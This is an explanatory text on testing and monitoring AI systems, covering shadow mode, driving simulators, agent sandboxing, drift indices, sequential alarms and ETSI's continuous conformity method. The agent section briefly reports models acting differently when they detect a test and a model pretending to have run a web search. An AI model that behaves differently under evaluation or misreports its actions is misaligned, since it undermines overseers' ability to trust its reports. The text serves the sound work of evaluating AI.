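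Even specialists doubt the statistical corrections. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls their benefits questionable and says that in the most relevant case, where the missing outcomes depend on unrecorded risk, nobody can test whether the chosen correction is appropriate. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), whose title uses a statistical term unrelated to shadow mode, re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000, of whom 169 defaulted. The paper reproduces a published correction for the rest and concludes that the data are not enough to determine what it corrects for. Without any assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%.

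Lending to a random sample is the only one of the four approaches that lets the lender observe the missing outcome. It is no longer shadow testing, because 200 people receive real loans, and 30 of them default. The lender could reduce the losses by offering smaller loans, but it would then have to assume that people repay small and large loans equally well.

A silent trial cannot fully check a model for a disease that doctors confirm only in patients they already suspect of having it. *AI as an intervention* gives the example of models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. The diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so the trial can check the model only on patients whose doctors ordered one. The patients whom doctors overlooked, and whom the model is supposed to find, have no echocardiogram result to compare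 with its prediction. A hospital could offer echocardiograms to a random sample of them.

This problem affects only some claims. A reviewer can check whether the hiring tool read a nursing registration correctly on any CV, including those of rejected applicants. But to show that the tool picks better nurses, the provider would need evidence about the people the hospital group never hired, and it has none.

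### The next scene on the road

Each decision a driving system makes affects the inputs to its next one. Suppose a model runs in shadow mode while a person drives round a corner, and the model's steering would have left the car pointing 2° too far outwards. Twenty metres later, the car would have been 70 cm off the driver's line, and the model would have had to recover from there with a different view of the road. In shadow mode, every camera image comes from the driver's position instead, which in effect corrects the model's mistake before its next decision.

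Braking raises the same difficulty. If the model had been driving and had slowed down earlier, a pedestrian might have stepped out or the car behind might have come closer. The recording shows only how people responded to the human driver.

Researchers can measure how much this matters by comparing open-loop tests, which score a model's plans on recorded scenes, with closed-loop tests, in which the model drives a simulated car and has to deal with the results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ordinary turns at junctions. Six leading models passed an average of 36% of the turns in the closed-loop test. Four of them also had scores on NAVSIM, a test based on recorded drives, where 86% to 95% of their plans for turns succeeded under a stricter rule. Most of the closed-loop failures did not involve traffic. The cars typically ran off the road or hit something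 beside it.

Turning the car by only 4° at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Correcting the heading in the plans fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while a correction of the same size in a random direction fixed three. When one model started from the human driver's positions, its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of images inside a junction, compared with 12% when it continued from its own positions.

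Tests on recordings can still help compare models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable relation between driving performance in simulation and the older measure, a plan's distance from the human driver's path. NAVSIM's newer score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). The main exception was a very cautious system that came third on recordings and fifth in simulation, which deducts points for driving too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample, and even an accurate ranking is compatible with the large gap in pass rates that Gao and colleagues found.

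A provider can use simulation to continue from the moments in a shadow log where the model and the driver disagreed, but it then has to decide how other road users behave. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), other cars can repeat their recorded movements, which are realistic but don't respond to the tested car, or an algorithm can control them, which lets them react but may make them behave unrealistically. In one of the simulators in Gao and colleagues' study, a replay of the human's own drive scored 0.88 out of 1 on the empty road but 0.15 after the simulator added scripted vehicles, because the replayed car could not react to them.

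Results also vary between simulators. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, and models did best in the simulators their developers had used. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore advises researchers to support any strong claim with at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulation that reacts. Before release, a provider would still need to let the model steer a real car, first on a closed track and then with a trained driver ready to take over.

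### 275 million miles without a death

Even a realistic test reveals little about very rare events. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

The calculation is the one used earlier for 598 CVs, with miles in place of applications. With a chance F of a death in any one mile, the fleet has to drive n miles without one, where n is large enough to bring (1 − F)ⁿ down to 5%:

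n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for a very small F the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This minimum assumes that the fleet has no fatal accident. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect 96 deaths. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

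Shadow miles don't count towards the 275 million because a human is driving. The shadow system cannot cause a death, and the deaths it would have caused are missing from the record, so shadow mode gives no direct evidence of the system's fatality rate, however many miles a company drives.

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven about that far, but only by carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, with over 4 million more each week, and the total had reached 270 million by September. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, or 47 crashes avoided. That implies roughly 50 expected crashes and three actual ones, which is a convincing difference.

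Waymo's figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not establish the death rate. Evaluators choose more common events because they can be compared over fewer miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 50 crashes causing death or serious injury in 220 million miles, so a fleet with none would need only about 13 million miles to demonstrate a lower rate. Waymo may not have driven that far in a city where its service is new. In Atlanta, it had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. Adding up miles over several years also assumes that the risk stayed constant while the company updated its software.

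### Agents that must not act

The problem of the next scene is worse for an AI agent, because its outputs are actions. Suppose the hospital group runs a recruitment agent beside its human recruiters. If the agent emails applicants, they may receive two invitations, or an invitation and a rejection. If it changes an application's status in the database, the recruiters will see the change and may act on it. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore defines shadow mode for agents as running on real inputs while blocking external changes and irreversible actions. It recommends this stage for finding privacy leaks and measuring how often real cases fall outside what the agent was built for.

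Once the software blocks an action, however, the run begins to differ from real use. Suppose the agent tries to email a nurse to ask for a missing certificate. If the software returns an error, the agent may try a workaround that it would not have needed in real use. If the software falsely reports that it sent the email, the agent waits for a reply that will never come, and may then reject the nurse for failing to respond. With a 5% chance of a blocked action at each step, only 36% of runs would get through 20 steps without a blocked action.

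Developers have three main ways to let the run continue:

| Method | What happens to the agent's email | What it can test | How it differs from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | A language model writes a plausible result | Long runs with many actions | A real applicant might have answered differently |
| Isolated copy | It goes to a test mailbox, and any change of status goes into a copy of the database | Permissions, duplicate entries and faulty changes | Nobody replies, and the copy goes out of date |
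| Human approval | A recruiter reads it, then sends or rejects it | The agent and its supervisor on real cases | The agent has to wait, and real people suffer from any mistake the recruiter misses |

Simulated tools have the most evidence behind them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within two to five times the rates seen after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the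 test environment and the real one.

Those were chats, in which a model often does little besides write. To test agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. An unreleased model working on live systems could leak data or damage files during the test, so another language model simulated the results of the agent's commands. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

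To test realism, a third model was given one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. Without any of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is impressive, but the simulator and the judge used the same underlying model, and a result can look realistic without being what the real system would have returned. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. Simulation can still miss rare failures, too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

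Realism also matters because an agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. An agent whose emails all fail would have an obvious clue that it was being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

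An isolated copy tests whether the software carries out the changes correctly, which a simulator can only imitate. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for agents that work on software projects, describes four stages. The agent first only reports, then previews the changes it would make, then writes to a disposable copy, and finally writes to the live project. The preview is enough when the main worry is poor judgement, but the copy is necessary when permissions or simultaneous changes might cause trouble. GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later. The guidance gives no failure rates, so it supports the order of the stages but not any particular length of test.

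Requiring human approval is a form of limited release, because approved actions take effect. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) sketch how it could work in a laboratory that examines tissue samples in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*. An agent proposes further tests on a sample, and software prevents it from ordering them until a pathologist agrees. They also suggest letting the agent assign routine cases to staff within set limits and refer exceptions to a person. Their review is conceptual and does not measure how many errors the approvers would catch.

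The safety of the arrangement depends largely on what share of the agent's mistakes the reviewer catches. If a recruitment agent proposes 200 actions a day and 1% are wrong, a recruiter who catches nine out of ten mistakes lets one through every five days. One who has grown used to clicking "approve" and catches only half lets one through every day. The employer can measure how many mistakes get through by having a second person review a random sample of approved actions. If the employer later drops the approval step, it needs a new test, because the earlier results describe the agent with a recruiter checking its work.

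## Monitoring a system after release

The claim about the hiring tool lapses after twelve months, or earlier if the conditions of use change, so somebody has to watch for such changes. Once recruiters are using the tool, the provider and the hospital group can keep measuring it against the 0.5% limit on missed nursing registrations. They should also agree in advance what they will do if it exceeds the limit, because recruiters with a backlog will find reasons to keep using it.

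### What to measure

The provider can collect five kinds of signal, which the table lists from most to least valuable:

| Signal | Example for the hiring tool | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and correct outcomes | Nurses who lost a job because the tool missed their registration | After months or years | Rejected applicants rarely learn what happened |
| Reviewed samples | A reviewer compares CVs with what the tool recorded | Within days | Reviewers make mistakes too |
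| Human overrides | A recruiter shortlists someone the tool ranked low | The same day | Recruiters may have stopped looking |
| Model outputs | The share of applications with no recorded registration | At once | The applicants may have changed |
| Inputs | The mix of languages, file types and countries of training | At once | The tool may handle the new mix equally well |

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If recruiters used to promote 5% of low-ranked applicants and now promote 1%, either the tool has improved or they no longer read past the first page. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes users' response time among the indicators a hospital could track, along with override rates, alert volume and missing data. If the time recruiters spend on each CV fell from forty seconds to eight in the same month, they have probably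 stopped reading.

Reviews take less time when the reviewer checks only the applications where a failure can occur. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month and 910 of them list a valid registration. The tool can only have missed a registration in an application where it recorded none. At the 0.5% limit, there would be about 95 such applications a month, 90 from people without a registration and four or five where the tool missed one. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check them all in under five hours and find every miss. A random sample of 95 from all 1,000 applications would contain less than half a miss on average. To find registrations that the tool has invented, the reviewer would need a separate sample of applications where it did record one.

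### Early signals and late answers

Suppose a popular CV website changes its template in March and the tool's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The mix of templates changes at once, but nobody yet knows whether that matters. The number of applications with no recorded registration rises from about 95 a month to 104, which is within normal monthly variation. The reviewer finds about 14 misses instead of four or five, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If the hospital group instead waited six months for evidence from its hiring results, the tool would miss about 55 more registrations in that time than at the old failure rate.

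Some systems make predictions that no reviewer can check at the time. When a lender approves a loan, for example, nobody can say whether the borrower will repay it. The lender might count payments missed in the first three months as an early warning, and check that measure against the eventual defaults on loans from two years ago. But the result may no longer hold for new loans. If the lender has since started offering a payment holiday at the beginning of each loan, early missed payments will fall whether or not the borrowers are any safer.

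Early signals are therefore best used to decide what to check. A sudden change of template could prompt a review of 200 extra CVs, but it would be a poor reason to withdraw the tool before anyone had read those CVs.

### How far the inputs have moved

A common measure of drift in the inputs is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share in the original test, e, with its share now, a. The index adds up one term for each category:

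PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If half the CVs in the test were PDFs and half were Word files, and 70% are now PDFs, the PDFs contribute (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.067. The Word files contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. No term can be negative, so a rise in one category never cancels a fall in another. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, but these thresholds don't follow from the formula.

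The PSI can reach 0.17 without the tool becoming less accurate. If the tool reads PDFs and Word files equally well, its failure rate has not changed, and if it reads PDFs better, the rate has fallen. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which clinically meaningful drift occurred without a marked change in overall performance.

The PSI can also stay at zero while the correct answers change. For example, a new agreement might make a neighbouring country's nursing registrations valid from 1 July. If July's CVs look just like June's, the PSI is zero. But the tool still ignores these registrations, which was correct in June and is now a failure. If 2% of the applicants with a valid registration hold one of them, the failure rate rises above 2% on 1 July.

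The PSI can also understate the effect of growth in a rare category. If scanned CVs grow from 1% of applications to 3%, the PSI is only 0.02. But if the tool fails on 20% of scans and 0.1% of other CVs, its overall failure rate has risen from 0.3% to 0.7% and crossed the limit. With small samples, the PSI can indicate a change when there is none. For ten equally common categories and 100 new applications, it averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed and exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. A category that was absent from the original test makes the formula divide by zero, so analysts have to substitute a small number or merge categories.

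Even a monitoring team that knows the true outcomes can track the wrong metric. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which calibration deteriorated while discrimination stayed relatively stable. For example, a model might correctly give three equally large groups of patients risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, until a new treatment halves all three. The model still ranks the groups correctly, and its AUROC, which measures discrimination, falls only from 0.69 to 0.66. But a hospital that intervenes whenever the predicted risk exceeds 15% would keep intervening for the middle group, whose true risk is now 10%.

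### False alarms from frequent checks

People with a monitoring dashboard tend to check it every day. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The chance is the same for 30 such checks run on one day. A team that investigates false alarms every month is likely to ignore a real alarm eventually.

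The provider could reduce the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.17%, which brings the total for 30 checks back to 5%. But the stricter checks would take longer to detect a real fault, and on the 31st day the total would exceed 5% again. If each check instead tests all the data collected so far, false alarms build up more slowly because the tests overlap, but a provider that keeps testing at the 5% level indefinitely is certain to get one eventually.

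Ordinary variation also makes monitoring harder. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that kept an AUROC of about 0.70 for 19 weeks after release, although it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off even though the model's overall performance was steady. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One, a clinical informaticist, said that the predictions at their institution always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. A useful monitor there would compare each Monday's predictions with those from other Mondays.

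### A sequential alarm

A sequential test lets the provider check the results after every case without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. The fixed-sample bounds from the claim don't allow this, because they are valid only for a single check of a sample of a size set in advance.

To distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%, the provider starts with a score of 1. A failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the score by 3. A success is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each success multiplies the score by 98.5 / 99.5, or about 0.99. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

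If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the average score after the next case equals the current score, because 0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × 0.98995 = 1. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one euro and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 euros. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the tool's whole life, even if the provider checks the score after every application.

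The alarm sounds if the tool fails three times in the first 32 cases, four times in the first 142 or five times in the first 252. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, it sounds after about 520 cases on average, which would take the hospital group two or three weeks at 910 registered applicants a month. The usual formula gives an average of about 460 because it doesn't account for the last failure normally taking the score well past 20.

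This test is poor at detecting a smaller increase. At a true rate of 0.8%, the tool exceeds its limit, but the score tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound. The provider could run a second test designed for 0.8%, which multiplies the score by 1.6 after a failure. That test needs about 3,900 cases on average, or more than four months of applications. If the provider runs both tests, it should set each alarm at 40 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

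A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases at a true rate of 0.3%, the score is typically about 0.001. If the rate then jumps to 1.5%, it takes about 1,500 more cases for the score to reach 20. Engineers often use a version called CUSUM, which resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This reduces the average delay to fewer than 400 cases, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds. A tool exactly at the limit would cause a false alarm about once every 5,000 cases, or every five to six months.

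Both versions, like the fixed-sample test, assume that cases are independent. If one recruitment agency sends three CVs in the same unreadable template, that single fault multiplies the score by 27.

### When another model does the grading

A reviewer can check 95 CVs a month but not everything a chatbot writes. Suppose the hospital group's recruitment agent sends applicants 10,000 replies a month, and a second language model, the grader, flags 2% of them as containing wrong information. To work out how many replies are wrong, the hospital group needs to know the grader's sensitivity (the share of wrong replies it flags) and its specificity (the share of correct replies it does not flag).

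Human reviewers estimate these by grading a sample themselves. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99%, then:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0127

About 127 of the 10,000 replies (1.3%) are wrong. The grader flags 101 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 9,873 good replies, so only about half of its 200 flags are correct. It misses the other 26 wrong replies.

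The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. With the same 200 flags, the estimate would be 0.6% if the specificity were 98.5% and zero if it were 98%. To estimate a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point, people have to check about 1,500 good replies. They also have to repeat this check when the grader's supplier updates the model or when applicants start writing in another language, because either change can alter both error rates.

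Grading errors also slow down a sequential alarm. With this grader, true failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5% produce flagged rates of about 1.4% and 2.2%, which are much harder to tell apart. The formula that gave 460 cases for error-free grading now gives about 1,550. At 10,000 replies a month, that many cases arrive in about five days, so an imperfect grader that reads every reply can still raise the alarm sooner than a careful person who reads 100 a week.

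### When acting on a warning hides its accuracy

After release, a system can change the outcomes that people use to judge it. Take a hospital model that warns of deterioration and flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without any intervention, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. The staff respond to every alert and prevent half of the 40 cases:

| | No one acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
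|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Deteriorations that the model flagged | 67% | 50% |

The model is as good as before and the hospital has prevented 20 cases of serious illness, but both performance figures have got worse. If the monitoring plan required at least 30% of alerts to be correct, the hospital would switch off a system that was helping its patients. Retraining the model on the new records could do more harm, because the model would learn that patients like those 20 are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

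El Arab and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues demonstrated this effect, and that monitoring that accounted for it could avoid harmful retraining. The same effect may also have influenced the results for CHARTwatch, whose alerts were correct slightly less often after release than in silent mode. Successful treatment and a weaker model could each explain some of that fall, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell them apart.

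Withholding a random share of the alerts would show what happens to flagged patients when nobody acts on an alert. That may be acceptable for a model that predicts missed appointments, but it is very hard to justify when the patient might die. For dangerous conditions, a hospital can ask a clinician to record at the time of the alert whether the patient was already getting worse. It can also track deaths and emergency transfers across the whole ward, which should fall if the alerts help. Both measures are less precise than a comparison with patients whose alerts were withheld.

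### What the FDA asked

US policy on monitoring medical AI has so far consisted mostly of recommendations and questions. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) describes draft guidance from early 2025 that urged manufacturers to adopt a monitoring plan as part of their quality systems. The plan would set out how the company collects data, detects changes in performance, looks for causes such as drift, and issues corrections. Manufacturers could cite the plan in an application as a way of controlling risk.

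Later that year, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought evidence on how this works in practice. The agency noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment. It asked what companies and hospitals measure, where they get the data, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they divide the work between experts and automated checks. It particularly wanted methods that hospitals or clinics already used at scale. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* (2025).

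The request imposed no new duties. The FDA described it as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance, and promised only to consider comments received by 1 December 2025. Yoo and Bailey thought the agency might one day require monitoring plans in applications. They also wrote that the FDA's next step was unclear, given the administration's interest in speeding up the use of AI in healthcare.

### Reporting on automated vehicles

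Vehicle regulators have gone further and specified what manufacturers must report. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help with steering, braking and accelerating while the driver remains responsible. Under its original text (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), a manufacturer must notify the approval authority as soon as practical when it learns of a safety-critical occurrence. The duty applies if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a crash just because the system switched itself off shortly before impact. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system was involved and reports the result, with any planned remedy.

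It must also send the authority a report at least once a year. The report gives the number of safety-critical occurrences, how often the system switched itself off, and how often it took over because the driver had stopped responding. It also gives the number of vehicles with the system and the distance they drove with it active and passive, because without the distances nobody could tell whether 20 crashes in a year were many or few.

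The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in the 2022 version on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to report critical occurrences without delay. A critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the automated system is engaged and that causes an injury needing medical assistance, causes damage above a certain threshold or sets off an airbag. Manufacturers have one month to report some other problems that need a remedy, such as a vehicle operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A yearly report must also show that the vehicle's safety in use is consistent with the assessment made before it went on the market. The AI Act requires providers of hiring tools to evaluate continued compliance, but it does not prescribe such a yearly comparison.

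Global rules for fully automated vehicles are close but not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved them and that they were expected to take effect in about a month. The binding version, UN Regulation 185, will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel text covers countries under a different agreement, including the United States. According to the US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each of those countries is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of that text. A country that decides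 it cannot do so tells the UN forum why in writing.

The new rules will make monitoring a larger part of the evidence. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the representative of Japan explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach makes sense because a vehicle encounters more situations than any test track can reproduce, but authorities will depend heavily on data that manufacturers collect about themselves.

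Regulators are still working out which safety indicators to use. Documents from the October meetings, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. The European Commission tested some leading indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, while the time left before a collision had an AUROC of 0.83.

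These are good results for signals that are available long before a fleet has had enough crashes to analyse. However, the records came from human drivers. An automated car may follow closely and safely because it reacts faster, or it may keep its distance and crash for some other reason. An authority would have to check the indicators against crashes in automated fleets before treating a low number of near misses as evidence of safety.

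### How often anyone monitors

The widest evidence on actual practice comes from American hospitals. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used survey answers from 2,562 hospitals, about three-quarters of which had machine learning or other predictive models in their record systems. Local evaluation has become more common:

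| Hospitals with predictive models that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Performance after release | – | 58.1% |

Roughly four in ten therefore reported no monitoring after release, or too little to count. The true share may be higher, since hospitals assessed themselves, usually through their chief information officers. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals report what proportion of their predictive models they have evaluated in each way, so a yearly glance at a dashboard and a weekly review with a named person in charge could produce the same answer. Hospitals will also struggle to report a fault in a model if they don't know who built it, and Huang and colleagues found that the share unsure who had developed their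 models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year.

Interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that much of this monitoring is limited. Most institutions used ad hoc methods, and the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres that build their own models. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier, and that the first improvement was an annual check. Another interviewee described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so they do not represent all hospitals, but they probably know more about monitoring than most of their colleagues.

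Nearly all of them knew that models deteriorate, so ignorance does not explain the neglect well. Owens and colleagues point to incentives. Hospitals gain prestige from new tools but little from maintaining old ones, and they are not always liable for harm they can claim not to have known about. A hospital that monitors its tools may find a fault it then has to pay to fix. A duty to report removes some of the advantage of not knowing, provided that the authority also asks why a hospital or manufacturer has nothing to report.

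Published studies of what happens after an alarm are rare. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 papers for their review of medical AI after development and included 18, of which only a few followed systems in live use. The most informative studies connected measurement to a decision. In a 2023 study of software that assesses skin lesions, consultants gave a second reading, and the team traced the causes of missed cases and compared software versions. A 2026 study by Cook and colleagues tracked how often staff used a system and how often images went to the wrong place. It also reported changes to the routing rules and the replacement of a model.

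Monitoring can also justify leaving a system unchanged. In 2023, Schinkel and colleagues ran a model related to blood cultures on live data without showing its outputs to clinicians. They tracked its performance together with admissions, the mix of patients, and the rates of positive and contaminated cultures. Performance stayed stable although the clinical context changed. A team monitoring only the inputs might have retrained the model unnecessarily.

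## Turning live measurements into a conformity status others can trust

Monitoring data are most useful to the company that collects them. A hospital group, certifier or authority also needs to know whether the readings mean that the system complies, and whether to believe them. In January 2026 ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, published a method for turning such readings into a conformity status. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, sets out six steps:

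1. Choose the requirements. The provider collects the laws, standards and company policies that apply to the system. Where they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.
2. Turn them into metrics and limits. For the hiring tool, the requirement "accuracy" could become "at most 0.5% missed nursing registrations, checked weekly". The provider has to justify the limit and describe the uncertainty of the measurement.
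3. Collect evidence. Software gathers logs, samples and test results on a schedule, whenever a new model goes live, and after events such as drift.
4. Compare the results with the limits.
5. Update the status to compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
6. Correct any fault. The next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The provider records its choices in a human-readable file that also configures the monitoring software. Stakeholders approve this file before the first run and again only after significant changes. The file can also contain queries for a supplier's results, so the hiring company could include the status of the general-purpose model it uses. That status would cover only what the supplier measures, which is unlikely to include nursing registrations.

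### Three ways to award the status

The provider collects the measurements in the same way on all three of ETSI's paths. The difference is who judges them:

| Path | Who judges the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider records its own status |
| Third-party assessment | An outside auditor with access to the reports and evidence | Usually an audit opinion or report |
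| Certification | An accredited certification body | A certificate, which the body can revoke |

Certification could be largely automatic. ETSI describes a "living certificate" that the certification body's computers renew or revoke as new data arrive. The provider would be liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, outside auditors instead report to a governing authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

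The AI Act does not require ETSI's method. ETSI presents it as a way to meet the Act's aims and expects that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. For now, a provider that follows the method gets no presumption of conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that this presumption comes only from harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal.

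A "compliant" status therefore cannot replace the declaration of conformity. A "non-compliant" status does not automatically cancel the declaration, but it still matters legally, because Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think does not comply. A provider that has recorded "non-compliant" in its own files will find it hard to argue that it had no such reason.

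### A leak rate that passes

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. One, ACME Support Solutions, sells an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The assistant might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, so the company requires that neither contain readable personal data. It scans both every week and after each release, using a language-analysis model to find names and a pattern search for email addresses and phone numbers. The company tolerates personal data in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries. In July 2025 the scan finds it in 0.3%, so the company reports the system as "conformant".

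The report excerpt gives no sample size. If 0.3% means three leaks in 1,000 entries, the company has not shown that its leak rate is within its limit, just as three missed registrations in 1,000 applications were too many in the earlier example. If it means 30 leaks in 10,000 entries, the upper confidence bound is 0.41%, which is low enough to show that the rate is within the limit.

Readers also need to know what the company counted. Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 replies and 90,000 routine log entries, and the scanner finds 300 leaks, all in the replies. The leak rate is 0.3% of all entries but 3% of replies. The scanner's errors matter too. If it finds only half the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate across all entries is 0.6%, which is over the limit.

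ACME set the limit itself, and its engineers documented 0.5% as an acceptable risk. ETSI explains that zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. Having a person check the scanner's findings would be a better response to false alarms than tolerating real leaks. At 100,000 replies a month, the limit would allow 500 to contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the example cites as a source of the requirement, contains no such allowance.

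### A drift index that fails

The other company, ACME Retail Analytics, predicts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. Each day it compares recent data with the training data, using the Population Stability Index (PSI) described earlier. The company's limit is 0.20, and in the first week of August 2025 the index reaches 0.27. A rise in the share of orders coming from phones from half to three-quarters would produce about the same value.

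The index has been above the limit for three days in a row, so the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The company must retrain the model on recent data and update the input scaling by 15 August. This is an advantage over a yearly audit because the shop learns about the shift within days and can order stock more cautiously.

But the correction is almost certain to restore the status even if it does not improve the forecasts, because the PSI falls automatically once recent data become the training data. If the August shift came from a short promotion, the retrained model could be worse in September. The company could do better by also measuring its forecast errors, since it learns the true sales figures a week later. It is also unclear from the example whether the shop should keep using the forecasts until 15 August.

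### Is this still a checklist?

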